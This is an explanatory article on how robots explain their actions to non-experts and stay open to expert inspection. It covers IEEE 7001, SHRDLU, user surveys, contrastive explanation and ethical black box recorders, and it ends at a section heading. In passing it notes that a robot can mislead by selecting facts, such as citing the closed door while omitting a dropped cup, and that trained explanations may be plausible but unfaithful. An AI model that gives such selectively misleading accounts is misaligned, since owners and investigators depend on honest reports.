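# Robots that explain their actions to non-experts and stay open to expert inspection

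## What it means for a robot to explain itself and stay open to inspection

An explainable robot can tell the people around it, in everyday words, what it did and why. A robot is open to inspection if engineers, safety certifiers and accident investigators can examine its records, its code and the workings of its controller, the part that turns what the robot senses into actions. A robot that shares a home or a hospital ward with the public needs both properties, because the people who live with it cannot read its code and its own account is not reliable enough for an accident investigation.

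*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) illustrates most of the problem with a household example. An owner asks a kitchen robot to take the used cups from the table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the table, so the owner expects it to go there first, but it drives to the dishwasher and opens the door. The robot is working correctly, but the owner cannot tell that from watching, because a robot that had misheard the request might behave in much the same way.

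One sentence would clear this up: "I am opening the dishwasher first because I cannot open it while I am holding cups." An engineer needs something else. Wang and colleagues wrote their robot as a belief-desire-intention program, a design that stores facts about the world (beliefs), goals (desires) and the plans it has adopted (intentions) as separate, named items. They ran it in simulation, without a physical robot. At the moment when the owner is puzzled, the items that matter are these:

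| Item in the program | What it means |
|---|---|
| storeUsedCup | the plan for dealing with a used cup |
| openDishwasherIfNeeded | a smaller plan inside that one |
| dishwasherDoor(closed) | the stored fact that set off the smaller plan |
| navigateTo(dishwasher) | the action that puzzled the owner |
| openDoor(dishwasher) | the coming action that will change the stored fact |

None of these five items includes the full hands, which are the point of the owner's sentence. In Wang and colleagues' formal model, every action also has preconditions, facts that must hold before it can start, and an engineer would look there for a rule that the gripper must be empty. It's also possible that a programmer simply wrote the steps in that order. Either way, the engineer has to read the code as well as the list.

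The engineer would also want to know where the stored fact came from. If the door was open all along and the camera software misread it, the robot's sentence would match its stored fact but still be wrong about the kitchen. The engineer could find the mistake only by checking the camera image and the time of the reading.

### Definitions and audiences

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines include transparency, but they complain that each document defines it differently and vaguely. Their paper describes a draft of IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE that is meant to define transparency more clearly. IEEE published the final version on 4 March 2022, according to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), and it applies to care robots and automated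 vehicles as well as to software such as medical diagnosis systems.

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to somebody with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of detail and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient. A kitchen robot that gives a soothing but invented reason isn't being honest. "I am working on your request" is honest but has almost nothing to do with causes. The table above is honest and relevant to causes, but its detail and form would make it useless to most owners.

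Explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. The draft defines it as the extent to which they can find out about the system's internal state and decision-making. The definition of transparency also includes the designers, so a good manual or a record of why the developers made a particular choice counts toward transparency, even though it doesn't come from the robot.

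The standard sorts the people concerned into five groups. Users, bystanders and the wider public are non-experts. The experts are safety certifiers, accident investigators, and the lawyers and expert witnesses involved after an accident. An engineer who repairs the robot is also an expert in this sense, because repair requires the same kind of examination, although the standard treats engineers mainly as the people who must apply it.

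Different experts want different information. A certifier asks for evidence that the maker tested the robot properly, which can include source code and, for a robot that learns, the origin of its training data. An investigator asks what happened around and inside the robot before the accident; Winfield and colleagues take the aircraft flight recorder as their model. Expert witnesses rely on the other groups' findings and may also ask how the manufacturer manages quality. The standard uses a scale of levels to grade how much information each group gets.

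Inspection means an expert's direct examination of the robot's records, code, plans or network, without relying on what the robot says about itself. *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016) uses the word more loosely, calling a robot transparent to inspection when its end user can ask for an accurate account of its capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs, reliability and any unexpected events. This is a demanding form of explanation, but the user still has to rely on the robot's own reporting, and an investigator cannot accept that.

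A robot may be understandable to people, able to talk about itself or open to examination. Robots quite often have some of these properties without the others, though the three are easy to confuse.

A robot can be understandable without speaking. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner that signals its few behaviours with lights and sounds, and they see no need for it to answer "why" questions. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) include legible motion among the means of explanation. This is movement shaped so that an onlooker can guess the robot's goal from it.

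A robot's ability to talk guarantees very little. Winfield and colleagues also invented RoboTED, a teddy bear that converses through an internet chatbot. Its original design keeps no log, meaning a time-stamped record of what a robot sensed, decided and did, so an investigator would have almost no evidence to work from after an accident. Fluent speech may even do harm. Sakai and Nagai (2021) observe in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that people commonly assume a robot will not lie and that what it knows is correct. People who assume this have little reason to check what the robot tells them.

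A robot can also be open to inspection without anyone understanding it. A worker beside a factory arm learns nothing from its log of every joint angle. Experts may not understand a system either. The people drafting the IEEE standard asked whether a system is transparent if one can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges. They also disagreed about whether a bare log is enough, and no definition settles that question. An explanation puts the log in context, but it is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors or bias that the raw record did not have.

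### Modular robots and learned networks

A robot's internal design greatly affects how hard it is to explain its actions to non-experts and to keep it open to expert inspection. In a modular robot, perception, planning, navigation and speech are separate programs that exchange readable messages. One program detects from the camera image that the door is closed and sends a message saying so. Another uses that message to plan the steps, and a third drives the wheels. Wang and colleagues' program makes decisions in this way, using named facts and plans. An engineer can save the messages and search for the one that was wrong, and a speech program can use the same messages to build an explanation for the owner.

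A robot's plan can be readable and still be hard to follow as it runs. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a robot that keeps choosing its next action from the current situation may call on the elements of its plan thousands of times a minute. Nobody could follow that as speech, so they suggest a diagram whose parts blink as the robot uses them. Some part of the robot is usually opaque, too. If a neural network processes the camera image, for example, the message "door closed" is easy to understand, but it isn't clear how the network got from the pixels to that message.

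The other way to build a robot is to train one network to do the whole job. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Given the owner's request, it may also go to the dishwasher first, perhaps because the people who demonstrated the task for its training did so. The model gets from image to movement through long chains of arithmetic, and none of the numbers in them has a label such as dishwasherDoor(closed). The state of the door probably affects the result somewhere in the computation, but nobody wrote down where or how.

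This makes it harder to produce an honest explanation for the owner, since there is no stored reason to report. A developer can train the network, or a second program, to supply one. An explanation is plausible if listeners find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. The trained explanation may well be plausible without being faithful, and the same doubt applies to the reasoning that some models write out before they act.

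Sakai and Nagai describe a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The only reason such a system can give for an action is that it should bring the most reward over time. That reason applies to everything the system does, so it doesn't explain any particular action. Sakai and Nagai see more promise in systems that plan with an explicit model of their surroundings, which restores some of what a modular robot has from the start.

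Inspection also gets harder for engineers, but it is still possible. The maker can record the images and motor commands and keep a copy of the network. An engineer can then run the copy on the recorded images, edit one to show the dishwasher open, and see whether the movement changes. This gives good evidence about what the network responds to. But each question takes a new experiment, whereas with a modular robot the engineer may only need to look up the answer in the log.

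Winfield and colleagues write that transparency might be very difficult to design into some systems, including neural networks in general and systems that keep learning. Continued learning also makes accidents harder to investigate. Unless someone saved a copy, the network being examined may no longer be the one that caused the accident.

Many robots combine the two designs, using a readable planner to choose the steps and a learned network to move the arm. The planner's record can show why the robot dealt with the dishwasher before the cups, but not why the gripper dropped a cup. Neither design is open to inspection by default. The published standard, as reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, warns that many well-designed systems are not transparent and that transparency has to be designed in.

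### Early history

Machines have been able to answer "why did you do that?" for more than fifty years. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) presented SHRDLU, a program that took typed English commands and moved toy blocks with a robot arm simulated on a television screen. According to the abstract, the program had "a simple model of its own mentality" and could discuss its plans and actions as well as carry them out.

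*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) prints a long conversation between a person and SHRDLU, a simulated robot. When the person asks why it picked up a green pyramid, SHRDLU answers that it did so to get rid of it. The person keeps asking why, and SHRDLU gives a further reason each time: to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build the stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

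The program could give these answers because it reached each goal by setting up smaller goals and kept selected parts of the resulting tree in memory. Suppose it had to grasp block B1 while holding block B2. It first had to get rid of B2, which meant putting B2 on the table, which meant moving its hand. The program answered a "why" question by giving the goal one step up the tree. It put B2 on the table to get rid of it, and it got rid of it to grasp B1. It answered a "how" question by giving the smaller goals that served the larger one. In the same way, opening the dishwasher is a smaller goal that serves the goal of storing a cup.

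SHRDLU's answers were faithful because the structure that produced the action also produced the explanation. The program also checked questions against its memory. When asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it replied that it could not explain "a non-existent event". But when asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered that it did not know. It had found no example in the scene and, as Winograd notes, could not examine the details of its own programs.

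Similar abilities soon appeared outside robotics. Expert systems are programs that apply stored rules to a specialist's problems, and Wallkötter and colleagues trace explanation in these systems to the late 1970s. Their main example is MYCIN, a consultation program for infectious diseases that let users question its decisions.

British researchers had a different worry, that robots would mislead people about what they are. In September 2010 two of the country's research councils held a retreat on robotics, where the participants drew up five principles. These appeared online in 2011 under the name of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them. Principle four holds that robots are manufactured artefacts, that nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their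 machine nature should be transparent". The version for general readers refers to the illusion of emotions and intent. The group was concerned about commercial exploitation, since once a lonely person is attached to a robot pet, its maker could claim that the pet has needs and charge for them. In the group's view, a robot may still give an impression of intelligence if anyone who deals with it can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. The group found this principle the hardest of the five to phrase, and left open whether a bar code or a public register should provide this information.

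In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the funders feared the public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, but that the ban on deceiving users came from the participants. Bryson says the ban should, for example, keep owners from hiring a house sitter so that their robot will not be lonely. Some roboticists objected that their applications need deception, because a companion robot relieves loneliness only if its owner half believes in it. Bryson thinks this claim should be tested and doubts it, because people grow attached to fictional characters without being deceived about them.

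Principle four requires little by later standards. It concerns only what a robot is, so an owner can know that the robot in the kitchen is a machine and still not know why it went to the dishwasher. Theodorou and colleagues raised another weakness, that online technical documentation could satisfy the principle, leaving users to find and make sense of it. They wanted a mechanism inside the robot that reports its decisions as it makes them.

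By the end of that decade, researchers had produced a body of work on the subject but had not settled on a name for it. Wallkötter and colleagues searched ten years of publications, started with 263 papers and kept 32. The titles of those 32 referred variously to transparency, explainability, expressivity, understandability, predictability and communicability, and the reviewers concluded that these terms mostly had compatible meanings. Their own definition is a robot's ability to give information about its inner workings from which an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. This covers gestures and pictures as well as speech, but does not separately address experts who want to check the information at its source.

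*Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions* (Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan, 2020) introduces "Explainable Robotics" as a new research area and argues for it with a scenario about caring for elderly patients with dementia. Drawing on a Royal Society study, it adds that a developer may need technical details of how a system processes data, while an end user needs to know which factors counted and how they influenced the decision.

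A year later, Sakai and Nagai argued more bluntly that much work on explaining AI serves experts who are debugging a model, and that the explanations it produces may mean nothing to anyone else. They imagine a system that diagnoses influenza and gives joint pain as the reason. People accept this explanation because it agrees with what they already believe. If the system gave a scraped knee as the reason, people would not be convinced, even if the scrape had weighed heavily in the calculation.

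## What non-experts ask a robot, and which answers help them

Research on robots that explain themselves has mostly covered "why" questions, like those SHRDLU answered about its green pyramid. But when Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues asked 100 people what they would want to ask a household robot, only about one question in ten was a "why" question (*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, 2025).

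### The questions people ask

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant watched four or five videos, averaging 35 seconds, and read two written reports. The videos came from demonstrations by laboratories and companies and showed robots folding shirts, making waffles or feeding a cat. The reports listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included a mishap such as a broken plate. Participants then wrote questions for the robot and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to them that a robot could answer each one. The instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself and ruled out off-topic questions, such as ones about the weather.

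One researcher sorted the 1,893 usable questions into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them.

| What the question is about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What happened during the task | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" |
| What the robot can do | 12.6% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
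| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| The state of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How the robot knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| The robot's mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
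| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "Are other humans able to give you tasks?" |

These questions require very different information. The robot can answer the one about the salad from a record of the objects it handled. To say whether the food is safe, it must have measured something, probably the temperature. To say whether it can also wash the dishes, it needs a list of its own abilities or some way of predicting them.

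Some questions are hard to interpret. One participant asked whether the robot wasn't afraid that a plate would fall if placed so near the edge of the counter. This could be a question about the robot's judgement or a polite way of telling it to move the plate. Wachowiak and colleagues also excluded 144 entries, most of them commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?", but a robot in a real kitchen would have to deal with those too.

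The order changes when people rate the questions by importance. Questions about potential problems are among the rarer ones but had the highest average rating, 4.01. They cover what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it makes sure it acts correctly. "Why" questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest score, just above the 3.53 for questions about the robot's mental state.

This gap is easy to overstate because participants rated only the questions they had written themselves, and every category averaged above 3.5. Some people also gave higher ratings overall, and this personal baseline typically varied by 0.58 points, more than the 0.43 between potential problems and "why". Still, the ratings suggest that people want more than an account of the past. A record of yesterday's laundry, for example, can show what happens when the robot drops a shirt only if it dropped one that day.

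Of the 100 participants, 76 were novices, who rated their experience with robots at 3 or lower on a 7-point scale. Of the novices' questions, 23.3% were about what happened during the task, against 15.7% for the other 24 participants, and 9.8% were about the state of the surroundings, against 3.1%. The more experienced group asked more about potential problems and about how the robot made decisions. Few of them can have been experts in a strict sense, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot, so the comparison doesn't show what a safety certifier would ask. It is also rather tentative, because the more experienced group had only 24 people.

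People's questions also depend on how they learn what the robot did. After the written reports, 36% of the questions were about details of the task. After the videos, which already showed those details, only 16% were, and people asked more about the robot's abilities and mental state. An owner who comes home to a clean kitchen and a list of completed jobs is in much the same position as the people who read the reports, while somebody cooking beside the robot is closer to those who watched the videos.

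None of these people dealt with a real robot, and each saw a given robot do a given task only once. Wachowiak and colleagues suspect that people ask about a robot's abilities when they first meet it, and would ask more about departures from its routine after living with it for months.

### When people want an explanation

The low rating for "why" questions looks odd beside an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos and, after each one, asked them to rate six ways the robot could respond from 1 to 5: apologise, explain why it had acted as it did, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment.

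Four of the videos show the robot succeeding, according to the study's data repository, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024). The other twelve cover six kinds of trouble, with two videos for each:

- The robot makes an error, for example by knocking a box off the table while trying to grasp it.
- It is unable to do the job, because the crisps it should fetch are on too high a shelf.
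- It succeeds, but in a roundabout or needlessly slow way.
- It violates a social norm by driving between two people who are talking, so that they have to step back.
- It is uncertain about a location or a path.
- It meets unforeseen circumstances, such as an out-of-order sign on the door it was meant to use.

A "why" explanation was one of the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. The other responses were useful in far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant correlations between people's preferences and personal factors, such as their general attitude towards robots.

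The two studies' results may seem to conflict because they covered different situations. The question dataset relied mainly on demonstration videos, in which things go well, and ordinary success was the only case where the 2024 participants did not rank an explanation near the top. People seem to want reasons mostly when something has gone wrong or looks wrong, so they have little cause to ask for them when watching a company's demonstration video.

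Non-experts don't want a running commentary either. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave several language models written descriptions of the same 16 situations. The best model, GPT-4, ranked the situations much as people had, with an average correlation of 0.82. But it rated saying what is happening and announcing the next action about 1.8 points higher than people did. People often gave between 1 and 3 to remarks that GPT-4 considered well worth making. GPT-4 is now old and newer models may judge better, but that wouldn't change the human ratings.

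People seem to want a robot to explain a failure in words even when its movements already hint at the cause. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a Baxter, a two-armed robot, fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how much the arm movements revealed and whether the robot shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions, but what they wanted to know depended on the robot's movements. They asked why it had disobeyed when it shook its head without moving its arm, and what it was trying to do when it kept moving its arm.

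Most of these situations probably have surprise in common, which Wang and colleagues measured in a survey that accompanied their work on a kitchen robot. Thirty-three students, doctoral researchers and academic staff read about household tasks in which the robot did something unexpected. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. A person with an even chance of wanting an explanation would therefore have about a 77% chance if they were one point more surprised.

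The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. That interval may be too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and a plain logistic regression treats the answers as independent. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Wang and colleagues turn this finding into a rule that a robot can apply as it works. For each action *a*, the program keeps a set N(*a*) of the actions that a user would expect next. When the robot adopts a plan, the program checks each pair of consecutive actions. If the second action is not in the first action's set, the program marks the second for explanation and adds it to that set, so the same pair will not trigger an explanation again.

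Suppose the only expected action after opening the dishwasher is to put something in it. The first time the robot opens the dishwasher and then drives to the table, it explains why, and it doesn't explain that sequence again. A programmer can fill the sets of expected actions in advance with pairs that usually go together, such as opening a door and driving through it. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every action the first time it occurs. Each person can have separate sets, since whoever ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is heading for the kitchen and a housemate may not.

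This is a very simple model of surprise. As printed, the procedure compares only neighbouring actions within a plan, so it never tests the first action, which may well be the puzzling drive to the dishwasher. The program also treats a sequence as familiar after a single explanation, even if the user wasn't listening. More seriously, the rule covers only actions the robot is about to take, whereas many of the situations in which people want an explanation are failures, such as dropping a box, which the robot did not plan. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype but have not yet checked with users whether the rule identifies the moments that surprise them.

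### What a useful answer contains

The same 33 people also rated six kinds of explanation for each unexpected action, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). The table gives an example of each kind for the dishwasher case, but the wording is not the survey's.

| Content | Illustration | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Key circumstances | "The dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it with cups in my hands." | 4.38 |
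| Key circumstances and a redundant action | The same, followed by "Then I will drive to the table." | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cups are on the table, the cups are used…" | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I intend to open the dishwasher, fetch the cups, load them…" | 3.34 |
| The goal only | "I am tidying the kitchen." | 1.59 |
| The action only | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |

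The large gap is between the bottom two rows and the rest. An owner watching the robot drive to the dishwasher learns nothing from hearing that it is going there. Hearing the goal is no more informative, because the owner set it. The goal might be more useful to a visitor who hadn't heard the request, but the survey did not test that. The differences among the top three rows are small for a sample of this size, though they all favour answers that leave more out.

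An answer can also be too short. *REX* (2024) examined robots whose instructions conflict with existing rules. Some participants were told only that there was a conflict, and one objected, "but what rules? Why?" Of those who heard the detailed reasoning, 61% said it gave them background they needed to understand and accept what the robot did. Some said it also taught them how to phrase later requests. For robot navigation, *Influence of different explanation types* (2024) reports that people generally rated explanations based on a constraint highly, and that apologetic ones did badly on every measure. The owner's sentence about full hands is based on a constraint.

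Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a theory that fits much of this. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and complained that most engineers building explainable AI relied on their own intuitions instead of this research.

Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. A person who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. The answer to "Why did you go to the dishwasher?" depends on the foil. If the owner expected the robot to go to the table, the answer is that the robot needs free hands to open the dishwasher door. If the owner expected the robot to go to the sink, the answer is that the request was to load the dishwasher.

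According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), people ask contrastive questions when an event surprises them because they expected a different one. The foil is the event they expected. A foil also makes the question easier to answer, since the robot can ignore every cause that would have been the same in both cases. For example, it can leave out the electricity supply and the layout of the kitchen, which would have played the same part in a drive to the table as they did in the drive to the dishwasher.

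People rarely name the foil. In Wachowiak and colleagues' dataset, only 28% of the "why" questions do, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" For the rest, the robot has to guess. If someone asks only why it chose the orange, the other fruit on the table is a reasonable guess. The foil is harder to guess when an owner asks why the robot drove to the dishwasher, because only the owner knows what they expected it to do instead.

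*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher Ruben doubts whether causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could handle the contrast anyway. This matters less for a robot's designers than for philosophers, because even if Ruben is right, a contrastive answer deals with a single event, so it is simpler to produce than a general account of how the robot works.

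Miller also describes explanations as selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a very long list, and their biases influence the choice. Wang and colleagues' scores fit this description: longer lists of beliefs and intentions scored worse than the few facts that mattered. But selection also lets a robot mislead without saying anything false. For example, it can mention the closed door and leave out that it had already dropped a cup.

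Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. "I looked in the left cupboard because the cups are there 80% of the time" is a weak explanation unless the robot can also say why the cups are usually there. An explanation is also part of a conversation, so it depends on what the speaker thinks the listener already believes. Novices and experienced users may therefore need different answers to the same question. Choosing which facts to include is a separate technical problem, and the solution depends on how the robot makes decisions.

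### Beliefs, goals and "the robot wanted"

People explain one another's actions in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, a habit psychologists call folk psychology. De Graaf and Malle, cited by Miller, argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same kind of explanation from them. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, recommend that robots explain their actions in terms of beliefs and desires. They add that people treat deliberate acts and accidents differently. Listeners expect a reason for opening a door but only a cause for dropping a cup, so the robot has to know whether it is explaining a deliberate act or an accident.

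People attribute purposes even to machines without faces. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 participants did this when they explained how self-driving cars behaved in 14 scenarios.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) tested whether a robot's looks affect the explanations people expect from it. Each of 180 people in the United Kingdom saw a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot has a single gripper arm and scores about 10 out of 100 for human likeness. Nao, a humanoid, scores 46, and Nadine, which looks much like a real woman, scores 97. Everyone read the same description of an autonomous household robot and wrote the explanations they would expect from it for ten actions, which gave 1,800 explanations in all.

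Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a human mental capacity. By this measure, 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot were anthropomorphic, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with appearance was weak (0.18), and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. It is more striking that most explanations were anthropomorphic even for the Toyota robot, which looks nothing like a person. However, people mentioned sensors and scanning more often for this robot than for the other two.

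Kopecka and Such classed "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire and "The fridge was empty" as a perception, although neither contains a mental word, so these percentages do not show that most people expect a robot to say "I want". The study also asked what people expected to hear, which may differ from what they would prefer or find useful. Only two of the 1,800 explanations named an alternative that the robot had rejected. If Miller is right about contrast, people leave the foil out of their answers as well as their questions.

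People who say "the robot wanted" may not believe that it has a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that many studies examine how people attribute mental states to robots, but few examine whether people think those states exist. De Graaf and Malle analysed the wording of people's explanations, which does not establish whether those people believe the robot has mental states.

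Whether it is fair to say that a robot "believed the door was closed" depends partly on the robot. In Wang and colleagues' program, the phrase refers to an entry that an engineer can find, and "believed" usefully allows for a camera error. A vision-language-action model has no such entry. The phrase may still help listeners predict what the robot will do, but they can't tell that the evidence for it is much weaker.

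The vocabulary can also lead people to credit a robot with abilities it doesn't have. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Of the viewers, 19% explained Pepper's behaviour by its belief that the person was deceiving it. Such a belief would require the robot to reason about somebody else's mind, which Thellman and de Graaf say such robots arguably cannot do. These viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task.

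A robot can avoid some of this by giving the reason without the mental verb. "To keep the plant healthy" gives the same reason as "I want to keep the plant healthy" without suggesting longing. Claims about feelings are harder to defend, and few people seem to expect them, since only four of Kopecka and Such's 1,800 explanations mentioned a feeling. Yet people ask robots whether they enjoyed a task. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a survey by the UK AI Security Institute in which 61% of respondents thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable.

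## Recording what the robot sensed, decided and why

When an owner asks what went into the salad, or why the robot drove to the dishwasher, the robot can answer only from what it kept after the action ended. SHRDLU could explain why it had picked up the pyramid because part of its tree of goals was still in memory. A robot that discards each goal on finishing it has to guess. Similarly, investigators cannot establish whether the dishwasher door was really closed if nobody saved the camera image. A later explanation can draw on general knowledge of how the robot works, but it cannot recover details of the event that nobody stored.

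### What a log contains

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what a recorder should keep for the humanoid robot Pepper, which has 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes camera images, sound, screen touches, battery level, internet connection and the robot's position in the building. It also includes everything the robot said or displayed, and its software's main decisions.

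The recorder should keep both the position the software commanded for each joint and the position the joint reached. If a gripper stays half open, an engineer can then check whether the software commanded it to close. If so, the engineer looks for a jammed motor. Otherwise the fault is somewhere else. Ideally the recorder also keeps both the audio of a spoken command and the speech recogniser's transcript, so that an investigator can tell a mishearing from a bad decision.

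A log for the dishwasher example might look like this:

| Time | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 18:02:11.2 | Sound | clip 88 saved |
| 18:02:11.9 | Recognised speech | "put the used cups in the dishwasher" |
| 18:02:12.0 | Plan | storeUsedCup |
| 18:02:12.1 | Camera | image 417 saved |
| 18:02:12.3 | Stored fact | dishwasherDoor(closed), from image 417 |
| 18:02:12.4 | Decision | navigateTo(dishwasher), not navigateTo(table) |
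| 18:02:12.4 | Reason | door is closed; openDoor needs an empty gripper |
| 18:02:12.5 | Motor command | both wheels forward at 0.40 m/s |
| 18:02:12.6 | Motor reading | left wheel 0.39 m/s, right wheel 0.40 m/s |
| 18:02:19.7 | Decision | openDoor(dishwasher) |

A speech program could build the owner's sentence about full hands from the two entries at 18:02:12.4. An engineer who doubts the sentence can look at the door in image 417.

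If the robot had kept only its inputs and outputs (the sound clip, the image and the wheel data), the log would still show that someone made the request and that the robot then drove off, but not why. The entries would be the same if the robot always went to the dishwasher first, whatever the state of the door, or if its speech recogniser had turned the request into "open the dishwasher". These faults need different repairs, and an engineer could not tell from the shortened log which one was needed.

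The reason entry exists only if a programmer made the empty gripper a condition in the program and had the program log it.

Time stamps matter because the entries come from separate programs, sometimes on separate computers. If the camera's clock runs half a second fast, the robot may seem to have braked before it detected the obstacle.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed a standard recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They modelled it on the flight data recorder and argued that without one, robots were unlikely to win public trust. The name reflects their view that it would be unethical to leave the recorder out. The project that grew out of the proposal wanted the law to require one, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*

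A draft standard followed five years later. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published it as version 0.1, free for anyone to use and open to comment. It covers robots designed to interact with people and defines three types of record:

| Record | How many | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | one | the robot's name and maker, the recorder's version, and contact details for a responsible person |
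| Data data | one | the number of records stored, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | as many as fit | sensor readings, motor positions, images, sound, commands, replies and decisions |

When the memory is full, the recorder writes over the oldest robot data. Every record has a date, a time and a checksum, a short code that is computed from the record's contents and changes if they do. Robot data also include the robot's own clock time, in case it differs from the recorder's. In the draft's worked example, one command has a time stamp about eleven seconds earlier than the record before it, apparently because of a copying error. In a real log, an investigator would have to find out whether the clock had jumped.

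The decision field holds a four-digit code and, optionally, a reason in words. In a sample record from a small wheeled robot, two of the eight infrared sensors have raised readings, the wheels are turning, and the decision field holds code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". Each manufacturer or operator chooses its own codes, so an investigator needs the code list as well as the log.

The draft requires surprisingly little. In the robot data, only the record's size, time stamps and checksum are compulsory. The fields for sensors, motors and decisions are all optional, so a recorder could meet the specification without storing any decisions. The suggested timing is also coarse, with motor positions and short-range sensor readings recorded every two seconds and a camera image every ten. A cup that slips from a gripper at worktop height reaches the floor in less than half a second, so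 the whole fall could happen between two readings.

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues expect that the robot could also use the record to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge in a footnote that a robot reading its own black box would break this rule. A designer could probably avoid the conflict by sending each message to both a sealed recorder for investigators and an ordinary memory for the speech program. The two copies might diverge, but an investigator could compare them.

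Winfield wrote the first trial version of the ethical black box for the e-puck, a small wheeled research robot, and described it in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). It logged data from two motors, eight infrared sensors and the battery, along with a code for the robot's decision. A code of 2 might mean "turn left", and the log had room for an angle and a reason such as "avoid obstacle right". The team also built a version for another small robot, MIRO. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called the standard incomplete because it specified only the data and their format, and promised further versions.

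No later version appears to have followed by late 2026. The team presented the draft to robotics experts and policy makers at a British parliamentary group's round table, according to the Responsible Technology Institute at Oxford. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) still described it as a draft specification. The researchers kept publishing on accident investigation until at least 2025, but the recorder remains a research proposal with a few working prototypes. Cars are much further ahead, with an IEEE standard for their event data recorders since 2004.

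### The staged accidents

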